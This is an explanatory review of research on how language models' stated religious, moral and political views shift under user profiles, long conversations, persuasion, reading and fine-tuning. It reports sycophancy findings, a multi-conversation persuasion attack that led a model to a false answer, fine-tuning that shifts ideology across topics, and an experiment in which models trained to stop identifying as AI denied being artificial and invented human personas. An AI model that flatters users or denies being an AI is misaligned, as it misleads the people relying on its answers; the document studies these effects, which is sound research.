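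The experiment didn't test religion. Its system prompt also described the task as providing an analysis for a user with the given background, which a model could take as a request to tailor its comments. If models treat religious labels the same way, "I'm a Catholic" might change an answer about euthanasia even if the user disagrees with the Church.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona. The persona changed the model's starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user then moved the model from that position. A chatbot told to answer as a Catholic catechist may therefore start from a more Catholic position but be just as easy to move.

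A profile can affect unwarranted agreement as well as political opinions. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before messages that invited such agreement, it rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. It also rose after a conversation with somebody else's persona, so personal context seems to encourage agreement even when it doesn't match the user.

### The same question from a Muslim and an atheist

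*JaleesBench* (2026), a test of how well models advise Sunni Muslims, includes a user who wants to cut off a constantly critical mother for good. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether doing so would be wrong. Their messages are identical except that one mentions being Muslim and the other mentions being an atheist, so only that detail can explain a difference in the replies. The replies below are invented.

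| | To the Muslim | To the atheist |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "May God make this easier for you." | "That sounds exhausting." |
| Considerations | "Islam lets you refuse harmful demands but asks you to keep the tie." | "Think about your health, and whether you might regret it." |
| Verdict | "Yes, it would be wrong. Keep some contact." | "No, it wouldn't be wrong." |

The change of tone is ordinary courtesy. The considerations differ because the Muslim user has probably accepted an obligation that the other user has not, and a good adviser would want to know that. The verdicts are harder to assess. They contradict each other if the model is giving its own opinion of the same act both times, but not if it means that cutting off her mother would be wrong by the Muslim user's own standards.

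An experimenter would also need a version of the message that doesn't mention religion, and would need to run every version many times. Suppose the model answers "wrong" 70 times in 100 for the Muslim, 25 times for the atheist, and 30 times when the user mentions no religion. The model's response to the Muslim would then account for 40 of the 45 points between the two users, so it would be a mistake to say that the model adjusts its answers equally to please both.

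To distinguish tailored advice from sycophancy, both users could then ask about a neighbour in the same situation, without mentioning the neighbour's religion. The neighbour has not taken on the user's religious obligations, so if the model's verdict on the neighbour also depended on who was asking, it would be hard to defend as good advice.

Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *FaithfulBench*, ran an experiment close to the first part of this comparison. They wrote 555 personal dilemmas, each for one of eight traditions, and gave them to five models with no information about the user's faith, with one line identifying the user as a practising member of the tradition "who wants to live by their faith", and with a full guide to counselling someone in that tradition. Two LLM judges scored the advice the models gave after the user had objected once, from −1 (against the tradition) to +1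 (what a wise member of it would endorse).

| Tradition | Faith not mentioned | One line | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism and Sunni Islam | −0.03 | +0.40 | +0.71 |
| Eastern Christianity, Judaism and Protestantism | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.84 |

One line made a large difference, but it included what the user wanted, which "I'm a Muslim" alone does not. Because each dilemma belonged to a single tradition, the results don't show what the models would have told an atheist in the same situation. Humans did not score the full set of answers, and one of the two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

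### When adapting to a user's faith is good advice

Kadous and colleagues argue that a model which ignores the user's religion isn't neutral. In the low-scoring answers they read, they found the assumptions of secular counselling, for example that personal choice comes first and that guilt is something to relieve. In one case, a Muslim employee planned to miss Friday congregational prayer for a weekly meeting. Thinking Machines' model Inkling, which hadn't been told his religion, explained that the prayer was a distinct obligation and then told him that "only you can decide" whether to put it off. Kadous and colleagues accept that such advice is often good practice in secular counselling, but they object that the model replaces the user's standards with others and that this goes unnoticed.

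*LUCid* (2026), a test of personalisation, counts adaptation to the user as a success. Its judge approves an answer if it suits the probable values of someone of the user's religion, on subjects that include food, family roles and moral conduct. This standard is hard to dispute for food, since few people would call it sycophantic to leave pork out of a Muslim's meal plan.

Probable values are less reliable for moral questions, because people who share a religion disagree. Kadous and colleagues found this when they used one guide for six families of Protestant churches. With the guide, the average score was +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas but only +0.32 on Methodist ones. They then used the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions to answer 50 pastoral questions, and found that the advice differed in substance on 16% of them. Individual Protestants presumably differ more than their churches'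 documents do.

The opposing concern is that a model will tell people what they want to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026), another test of personalisation, counts it as a failure if a model consistently takes the user's side in moral dilemmas whatever the circumstances. But being faithful to a user's religion often means disagreeing with the user. Users in *FaithfulBench* press for the answer they want, and the faithful reply is usually to refuse it. A model that always agreed with its users would do badly on both tests.

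In one *FaithfulBench* dilemma, a Catholic must make a medical decision for a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal, and can't tell whether their faith is "wisdom or fear". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told that the user was a practising Catholic, rejected assisted dying, recommended palliative care and suggested calling a priest. One judge scored this response +1. The user then asked Terra to set the faith aside and say what would be sensible. Terra agreed to treat the question as one of medical ethics, and concluded that the father's own choice would carry great weight if he was competent and free from pressure. The same judge scored the full conversation −1.

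By the benchmark's standard, Terra's second answer counts as giving in. A defender could reply that the user had asked a different question and that the answer openly stated which standard it was now using. A Catholic who believes that euthanasia is wrong for everyone would find this unconvincing, because they would see the second answer as helping a vulnerable person toward a grave mistake. The disagreement is about how a model should respond to a believer who asks it to ignore their beliefs, which a benchmark score can't settle.

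*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reply as sycophantic if the user has signalled a belief or preference, the model shifts toward it, and in doing so the model gives up independent judgement or omits a correction it should have made. The prayer for the Muslim user and the mention of what Islam teaches about parents meet only the first two conditions. A verdict can meet all three if the model presents the user's standard as its own conclusion.

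Researchers apply different standards to religious claims, which affects how much sycophancy they report. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used treats faith-based claims as a separate category that should not be checked empirically. Anthropic's classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back and speak frankly. The company reported sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality, compared with 9% of all the personal guidance conversations it examined (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some of that difference could come from replies that respected a user's faith without endorsing it.

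Respect for a user's way of life gives a model no reason to change its answer about whether God exists. If it tells a Muslim user that God exists and an atheist user that God doesn't, it can't defend both answers as advice suited to the person, because they contradict each other. *FaithfulBench* can't be used to detect this, since it contains only practical dilemmas, not questions about doctrine.

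## Experiments with long conversations, persuasion and reading

Researchers have tested whether a model's stated values change over conversations thousands of words long, much of them about other things. They have also had models argue with each other or read whole books before answering the same questions again. Nearly all of the questions were about morals, politics or general values rather than faith.

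### Values after an unrelated conversation

In the 2023 experiments that used paragraphs about music, Kovač and colleagues also had ChatGPT exchange a few messages with GPT-4, which played a human user. The two models discussed chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke. ChatGPT then answered a questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, that measures ten personal values, including tradition, or respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. The topic of the conversation significantly affected the scores for all ten values.

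Psychologists describe the stability of such scores in two ways. Rank-order stability is high if several people keep the same order relative to each other on one value, so that whoever cares most about tradition today still does next year. Ipsative stability is high if one person keeps ranking their own values in the same order. Here are invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, for a model that plays three personas after two different conversations.

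| Persona | Chess: benevolence | Chess: tradition | Chess: power | Jokes: benevolence | Jokes: tradition | Jokes: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Nurse | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Artist | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

A common measure of how well two orders agree is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

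Here n is the number of items in the order and $d_i$ is the number of places that item i moves. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. On tradition, the priest falls from first to third, while the nurse and the artist each rise one place. The squares of these moves add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the rank-order stability of tradition is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5. After the jokes, the personas are so alike that tiny differences decide their order. But each persona still ranks benevolence first, tradition second and power last, so its ipsative stability is 1.

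In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of stability in 21 models. For rank-order stability, each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people, including Pope Francis and the Dalai Lama. For ipsative stability, the models answered without a persona. The table compares two of the most stable models with people in two long-term studies.

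| | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 (Tolkien), 0.50 (famous people) | 0.84 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 (Tolkien), 0.46 (famous people) | 0.73 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Models from the Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were generally more stable than those from the Llama 2 and Phi families. No model playing personas matched the rank-order stability of people, even though the models were compared across chat topics and the people across intervals of two or eight years. Because of this difference, the high ipsative figures don't show that Mixtral's priorities are as stable as a person's.

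Long-term studies of people also don't measure what happens just after a conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language model moved people's priorities toward values with a personal focus. By the next phase of the experiment, their scores had moved back toward where they started.

Kovač and colleagues had Mixtral play the Tolkien characters in longer conversations to test the effect of length. Its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters were drifting toward similar priorities, as in the invented table. The researchers suspect this happens because fine-tuning favours a single assistant-like character. If so, a chatbot told to answer as a catechist may sound more like the default Assistant as the conversation goes on.

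One of the tasks did concern religion. The models played the famous people, drew up a schedule and decided how much time to give to religious practice. Rank-order stability reached 0.68 on this task, higher than any model scored on the questionnaire. The evidence is limited because the task had only six questions. It also shows how consistently a model portrays other people's religious habits rather than how stable its own stated views are.

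### Newer tests of long conversations

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) used somewhat newer ones to simulate a society whose members talk to each other repeatedly. By the stricter of two criteria, values drifted in 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. These figures are probably too low, because the measure compares a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. The simulation was also inaccurate despite the low drift, because personas designed to be balanced between "survival" values, such as security, and "self-expression" values, such as tolerance, often came out closer to survival.

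Instructions given at the start of a conversation tend to have less effect as it continues. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested this by telling two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B, at the first turn to express either very high or very low benevolence, then asking them 100 questions about values in random order. The effect of the instruction diminished over the conversation in both models.

*Model vs. User* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that had no such instruction. They expressed their values most strongly in the first reply, then more mildly and in line with what the user was pushing for. In one condition, the researchers tried four methods of steering a model toward valuing power, and all four worked for the first three or four turns. With one method, the model had returned to favouring universalism (concern for all people and for nature) by turn seven, which a three-turn test would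 have missed.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's answers would change. They asked the model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked the question again. In the debate task, two assistants with opposing views tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one assistant spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer, using facts, moral values, social norms, empathy or the support of respected people.

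The other two tasks didn't involve an opponent. In the reading task, the model summarised one of 14 political works, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or Marx's *Capital*, cut to at most 80,000 words. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the work. Before and after each of these tasks, the model was asked 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and abortion. For debate and persuasion, it was given 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety requests, which are requests that a model might refuse as harmful.

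Each time, the model had to choose between two opposing statements. The table shows how often its choice changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
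| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The persuasion column gives the results for facts alone. With the other four techniques, GPT-5 changed its choice 60.8% to 65.7% of the time. The abstract describes Grok 4's 27.2% as the result of reading texts from the opposing side, but that figure is the average for all 14 works, seven conservative and seven progressive. On average, Grok changed 34% of its answers after the conservative works and 20% after the progressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27% and 9%, respectively.

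Research had less effect than reading, probably because the model never had the whole book in its context. The research program collected short excerpts and summaries instead, partly for copyright reasons. In the reading task, models given two conservative works changed more answers as the text grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with two progressive works any change usually came early.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform with loudspeakers, but their loudspeaker permit is delayed. The researchers first asked the model whether the city should allow the performance, then told it that it was the official in charge and asked what it would decide. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side the decision favoured.

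When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 faced persuasion of different lengths, their stated views changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew. The researchers suggest that longer conversations give models more opportunities to adapt their actions. The question about views also resembles the preceding argument more closely than the question about actions does. Once a model has conceded that the artists should perform, the obvious next step is to pick the statement that says so. Acting as the official also involves safety risks and procedures, which may take more text to outweigh.

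The measure of action is rather rough. In one example, GPT-5-mini classified permission with many restrictions as simple support for the artists. In a test with software tools, the model played a border official and refused entry to a traveller without documents. This counted as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official who favours looser controls might well have done the same.

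### How much would have changed anyway?

Models sometimes change their answers even when nobody has tried to persuade them. To measure this, a researcher can ask each question twice in new conversations, or have the model read a neutral text before it answers again. Geng and colleagues report neither control. They ran each debate with three random seeds and acknowledge that a fuller assessment would need more.

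If a model chooses one of two statements with probability p each time, the chance that two independent answers differ is:

$$P(\text{change}) = 2p(1-p)$$

A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would therefore change about a quarter of its answers by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B changed roughly that share after a debate. GPT-OSS-120B's rate also stayed between 22.8% and 24.4% under all five persuasion techniques. We would expect such similar rates if chance were responsible, but also if the model responded equally to any argument. Chance alone can't account for GPT-5's 72.7%, because the formula gives at most 50%, even for a model that chooses between two answers at random.

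The choice of questions makes this problem worse. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, and their moral dilemmas also came from a set on which the models took opposite positions. Suppose two models always give the same answer to half of a set of yes-or-no questions and answer the other half at random. If each model answered the whole set twice, it would change a quarter of its answers on average. If a researcher kept only the questions on which the models had first disagreed, all of them would be questions the models answer at random, and each model would change half its answers on average.

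More recent studies show that the missing baseline can vary widely. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers to difficult multiple-choice questions when reconsidering them without hearing from anyone else, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Moral verdicts may be steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared models' verdicts with and without hidden reasoning, and the share that changed ranged from 1% for Claude and Gemini to 9% for Qwen3.5. The researchers took the majority of three answers each time, which removes some chance variation, and didn't select scenarios for disagreement between models.

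For the political questions, the results after research serve as a partial control, because any random variation should have appeared there too. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so chance probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. By the same reasoning, chance explains at most about 11 percentage points of the 27.2% for Grok 4.

Chance also wouldn't explain the direction of the changes. Most models leaned progressive at the start, so random changes would move their answers toward conservatism whatever the models read. But Geng and colleagues report that progressive works moved the answers further toward progressivism.

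Even so, some reversals may reflect only a small change in view. Geng and colleagues also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. After *The Conservative Mind*, Grok 4 reversed 47% of its choices, and its ratings moved an average of 55 points away from its original side. After each of the seven progressive works, it reversed between 14% and 28% of its choices, but its average rating moved by no more than 1.2 points. Grok may have been nearly undecided on the questions it reversed, or moves in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

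### Drift or revision?

Even if an argument did cause a change, the change may be revision rather than drift, since a model that starts refusing a request because of a danger it had missed has revised its view for a good reason. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues think this made it more likely to persuade the other assistant that a request might be harmful.

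The persuasion techniques help to distinguish the two, because some offer better reasons than others. The support of admired people is usually a weak reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma, yet it changed GPT-5's answer 64.4% of the time, not far below the 72.7% for facts. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4, which changed 15.1% of its answers for admired people and 27.2% for facts. GPT-5's results therefore look more like drift, although a persuading model that invokes a famous philosopher may also repeat the philosopher's argument. The persuading model was also only told to use facts, and it may have invented some of them.

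A test with known answers gives clearer results. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to 17 models and then suggested answers one at a time. Models that had at first declined to answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. If they had been persuaded by the merits of the suggestions, they should have switched to the correct ones more often. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that repetition can be enough to weaken an answer. When models received the same message up to four times, their confidence fell over several rounds before their answers changed.

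It is harder to decide whether reading a book leads to drift or revision. In a smaller test with three conservative works and ten political questions, Geng and colleagues replaced the 200 sentences most closely related to each question with a redaction notice. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers, as it had with the full text. The researchers conclude that a work's overall framing matters more than its information on a particular topic.

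But Grok also changed 90% of its answers after reading only the 200 related sentences, so either part of the text was enough to change its answers. A general argument can also support a particular view. Someone whom Kirk persuades to distrust central planning may reasonably oppose rent control, even if the book never mentions it.

A better test would have the model read two opposing books, in one order for half the runs and the reverse order for the rest. A reader who weighs the arguments should reach similar views either way. A model that always ends up agreeing with the book it read last is drifting.

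People's responses to arguments could provide another standard of comparison for models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments with people's actual changes of mind after the same arguments and found only slight agreement. The difference depended on the argument's style and persuasive strategy, but not on the type of claim. But people also give in to bad arguments, so a model could differ from them by reasoning better.

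### What persuasion tests suggest about faith

A model's answers to moral questions seem to be among the easier ones to change. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, and the models abandoned those answers more readily in moral disputes than in mathematics. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding persuasive details to a personal story, such as an admission that the narrator had behaved this way before, changed 10.0% to 12.1% of models' verdicts about who was to blame. Across all the study's changes to the stories, verdicts that spread the blame changed 2.7 times as often as those that put it on one side. Some of the changed verdicts are probably reasonable revisions, since a pattern of bad behaviour is relevant to blame.

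In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), persuasion reversed 52.3% of the moral judgments of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and 37.6% of those of a version with 7 billion. Both models handle images and text. On questions of sanctity, a category closer to religion, the figures were 51.0% and 39.7%, so the models were persuaded about as easily on sanctity as on moral questions overall. Both models are small, and judging whether an act violates something sacred is different from saying whether God exists.

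*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) includes a factual question about religion, on which an attacking model tried to convince another model that Christian worship belongs to Islam. The attacking model argued that many registries classify a ritual by its "dominant doctrinal framework", and that submission and regular prayer fit Islam better. It refined the argument over five separate conversations, and in the fifth the other model answered "Islam". That model may only have been applying the attacker's definition, but its answer was still obviously wrong, since the question contained the correct answer.

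The question "Do you believe in God?" contains no such clue. But if a model has been heavily trained to say "As an AI, I don't hold religious beliefs", its answer might be harder to change than a model's choice between two defensible views on street artists. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both believers' and atheists' arguments, include unrelated conversations of the same length, and ask the question many times before and after.

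### Training a model to hold its position

Training a model to resist pressure risks making it resist good arguments too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model to keep a correct answer when a user pushes back. The model gave in to unsupported pressure 32.9 percentage points less often. But when it had a wrong answer and received evidence for the right one, it changed its answer 48.9 to 53.7 points less often. Training it only to accept evidence often had the opposite effect.

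Ordinary post-training can have a similar side effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that post-training increases the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives. Suppose a model scores "No" one point above "Yes", and a user's suggestion adds two points to "Yes", which changes the answer. If training increases the lead to three points, the same suggestion still adds two points but no longer changes the answer. A sound argument worth two points would also fail to change it. However, the same post-trained models gave up their answers more often than base models when a challenge contained no argument at all.

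Some researchers therefore reward the two abilities separately. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts, including resisting pressure and staying faithful to the information provided. Their method reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points on a test with kinds of pressure not used in training.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) presents a method that needs no further training. The model identifies which words in its context are pressure and which are evidence, and the method reduces the influence of the pressure and increases that of the evidence. This reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 points compared with the best alternative. When a false claim and good evidence appeared together, models followed the evidence 5.5 points more often.

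Reply length also matters. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model that can't finish its reasoning has a single tendency to change its answer when challenged, so discouraging sycophancy also discourages self-correction. With enough room to reason, sycophancy and self-correction become separate tendencies, and self-correction has the larger effect. A test that allows only a one-word reply may therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is in normal use.

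All these methods depend on someone deciding which messages contain evidence, and believers and sceptics may disagree about whether a user's account of an answered prayer counts. Either label builds a position on a disputed religious question into the training. The model will learn to move toward belief in response to such accounts if the developer labels them as evidence, and to discount them if the developer labels them as pressure.

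## Experiments that change the training data

Fine-tuning affects all of a model's later conversations, whereas persuasion or text the model reads during a conversation affects only that one. In the simplest experiments, researchers train a model on religious or political text and test it on the same subject. In others, they train it on one subject and find that its answers on another have changed, so a developer could alter what a model says about faith without using any religious examples.

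### Training on religious and cultural text

Training on religious text may improve a model's knowledge of a religion without making it answer as a believer. For *Building Domain-Specific LLMs Faithful To The Islamic Worldview* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 hadiths (reports of what Muhammad said and did), on 400 questions and answers about Islam, or on both. They then scored its answers to other questions by how closely they matched reference answers, with 1 being a perfect match. The model scored 0.386 after training on the hadiths alone, 0.403 after training on the 400 questions and answers alone, which had the same format as the test, and 0.402 after training on both. The test measures accuracy rather than stated belief, so an atheist who had studied Islam could also do well on it.

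Other researchers train models to predict how people in different countries answer surveys. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), fine-tuning GPT-2 on such answers made it better at inferring moral norms that vary between countries, but worse at inferring norms treated as uniform. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to faith, using the World Values Survey question "How important is God in your life?" The researchers have models answer as people from various backgrounds, then fine-tune them on the personas whose answers differ most from those of real respondents. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) instead uses written summaries of national norms, including one that describes Americans' beliefs about God, heaven and hell. Fine-tuning based on these summaries brought models' answers closer to the survey answers.

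These methods teach a model to portray a population. A model could learn to predict Americans' answers about God perfectly and still reply "As an AI, I don't hold religious beliefs" when asked what it believes. The portrayal can also become less accurate. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that post-training and fine-tuning on surveys erase differences between cultures.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, came closer to measuring a model's own stated faith. They took models that developers had already fine-tuned and exaggerated or weakened the effect of that training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds something to a long list of numbers, x. If a researcher has both the base model and its fine-tuned version, the difference between what their layers add is the contribution of fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues multiplied this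 difference by a factor α:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{base}_l(x_l) + \alpha\left[\text{tuned}_l(x_l) - \text{base}_l(x_l)\right]$$

The number α scales the effect of fine-tuning. A value of 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model, and 0 would give the base model. Raising α to 1.25 increased the agreement of Meta's Llama 2 13B with Christian beliefs by 24% on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Most of the other models also agreed more as α rose from 0.75 to 1.25.

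Nuti and colleagues take the Llama result as a sign that Christian beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data, but examples of a polite, conventional assistant might make Christian answers more likely even if none of them mentioned Christianity. Post-training also doesn't always make models more religious. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) found that safety fine-tuning reduced models' stated spiritual belief.

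### Following opinions through post-training

To find which stage of post-training changes a model's answers, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of models during training and asked each copy the same 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had 3 to 8 billion weights.

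For the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used either WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, or Alpaca, a set of practice tasks generated by a language model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral reply by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. The models had picked up the balance of opinion in the data, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

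People use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it political views. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from the older OpenAI model that wrote the replies. In the same way, a developer who trains a new model on an older model's conversations may pass on the older model's habit of declining to discuss God.

In the next stage, the researchers trained the models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this usually changes values very little, because the two answers in standard datasets tend to differ in tone or length rather than in the position they take. Their figures include some exceptions, such as climate change, where one training method raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.27 and another by 0.20.

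To test their explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Preferring supportive answers raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53, while preferring opposing answers moved it only partway toward opposition. PPO, an older method, changed support by at most 0.02, probably because it penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. So the same preferences can produce different opinions depending on the training method.

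The order of training also matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the mix of Republican and Democratic examples in each of up to three training stages. After the first stage, models trained on all-Republican, evenly mixed and all-Democratic data scored 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98 on a scale where higher scores are more Democratic. The effects of later stages were less predictable. One model trained on all-Republican data and then all-Democratic data ended up in the same political category whether its third-stage data was all Republican or all Democratic.

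Preference training may have a large effect when the training pairs compare how an assistant behaves. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined where a preference for harmless outcomes comes from, similar to the one Marks and colleagues found with their coin toss. It used two OLMo 3 models, whose makers publish a copy after each stage of training. The preference appeared suddenly in the Instruct model at the preference-training stage (DPO), but never appeared in the Think model, which went through the same stages. The Instruct model's DPO pairs ranked chat replies, while the Think model's contrasted strong and weak reasoning.

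*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used the same family of models to study when a model acquires its pattern of giving up some moral verdicts under pressure and keeping others. The base model's pattern had little in common with that of the final small Instruct model, with similarity scores between −0.02 and 0.15. The scores rose to about 0.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.9 after DPO. The Think model, which comes from the same base, scored no higher than 0.14. Two chatbots built on one base model may therefore be firm about different moral questions.

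Even so, when *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the English moral answers of another OLMo model to similar text in its training data, 96.4% of the matches came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. This is weak evidence about which stage influenced the answers more, because there is far more pretraining text to match. A small set of examples can also determine which of the many positions learned in pretraining a model expresses.

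### Training on one subject and testing another

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on political answers about one subject changes its views on others. They had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six subjects: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. After removing questions that touched on more than one subject, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on 1,000 answers about a single subject.

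GPT-4 classified the tuned models' replies as left, neutral or right. The score was the share of right replies minus the share of left ones, so it could range from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). Some of the shifts in GPT-3.5 came close to 2, the largest possible. Training it on right-leaning answers about race also made it lean strongly right on science. As few as 100 examples could shift a model's answers across subjects, and so could a larger dataset in which only 2% of the examples were partisan.

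Race and science are both political subjects, and Americans' views on the two tend to go together, so a model could have learned that connection from ordinary text. The insecure-code results from Betley and colleagues (2025) are more surprising, because programming has no obvious connection with a wish to harm people. Such results, often called emergent misalignment, prompted other researchers to look for unexpected changes after many kinds of narrow training.

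Training data can make a model agree with users more often even if the data contains no opinions. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model agreed with users more than twice as often after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another in each pair. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model. Training on those pairs alone produced more agreement than training on pairs that GPT had judged. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that post-training increased agreement with a user's stated position in all four open models it followed. A developer who changes the preference data to improve general quality may therefore also change how readily the model agrees with a believer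 or an atheist.

### What a model says it is, if not an AI

*What am I, if not an AI?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes an informal experiment in which its author trained two small chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to stop identifying themselves as AI. The training used about 200 prompts about the model's identity. It didn't specify what the model should claim to be instead, but the experiment produced a religious identity.

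Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply from 0 to 100 on three features. The reward was their weighted sum:

$$R = 0.60\,a + 0.20\,e + 0.20\,c$$

Here a measures how far the reply avoids describing the model as an AI, e measures how engaging the reply is, and c measures how coherent an identity it presents. These invented replies and scores show which kinds of reply the formula scores highly.

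| Reply to "What are you?" | a | e | c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a language model who loves talking about books." | 0 | 90 | 90 | 36 |
| "I'm not an AI." | 100 | 10 | 50 | 72 |
| "I'm Maria. My parents came from Mexico, and I sing in the church choir." | 100 | 90 | 95 | 97 |

Training compares several replies to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Once every reply avoids mentioning AI, they all get the same 60 points for it, so only engagement and coherence distinguish them. The author reports that the models settled on flat denials and evasive replies before the engagement score was added. The reward therefore seems to have encouraged the models to invent personal histories, though it doesn't explain why one of those histories was Catholic.

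Mistral nearly always described itself as the same woman, usually called Maria. The woman's name and country of origin sometimes varied at higher temperatures, but she remained Catholic and was usually an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. Llama described a wider range of people, mostly working-class Americans with outdoor jobs. When asked about an ordinary day, it consistently described itself as a park ranger called Emily.

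Both models denied being artificial when asked directly. But when asked what they were if not human, Mistral said it was a house cat and Llama named various wild animals. Even Maria's identity depended on the wording of the question, so it would be a mistake to treat her Catholicism as a settled view.

The author then asked the original and retrained models 40 questions, five of them factual and 35 on subjects such as immigration, guns and whether religious values should inform a country's laws. GPT-5.4-mini scored the replies for certainty and for position, from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive). The retrained models gave more direct answers in every category and more progressive ones on most topics.

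The progressive shift could result from the directness. Suppose a model gives neutral replies (scored 3) 80% of the time, progressive ones (5) 15% of the time and conservative ones (1) 5% of the time, for an average of 3.2. If training removes the neutral replies and leaves the other two in the same proportion, the average rises to 4.0. The model would look more progressive although its opinionated replies were no more progressive than before. Separate counts of neutral, progressive and conservative replies would show whether this happened.

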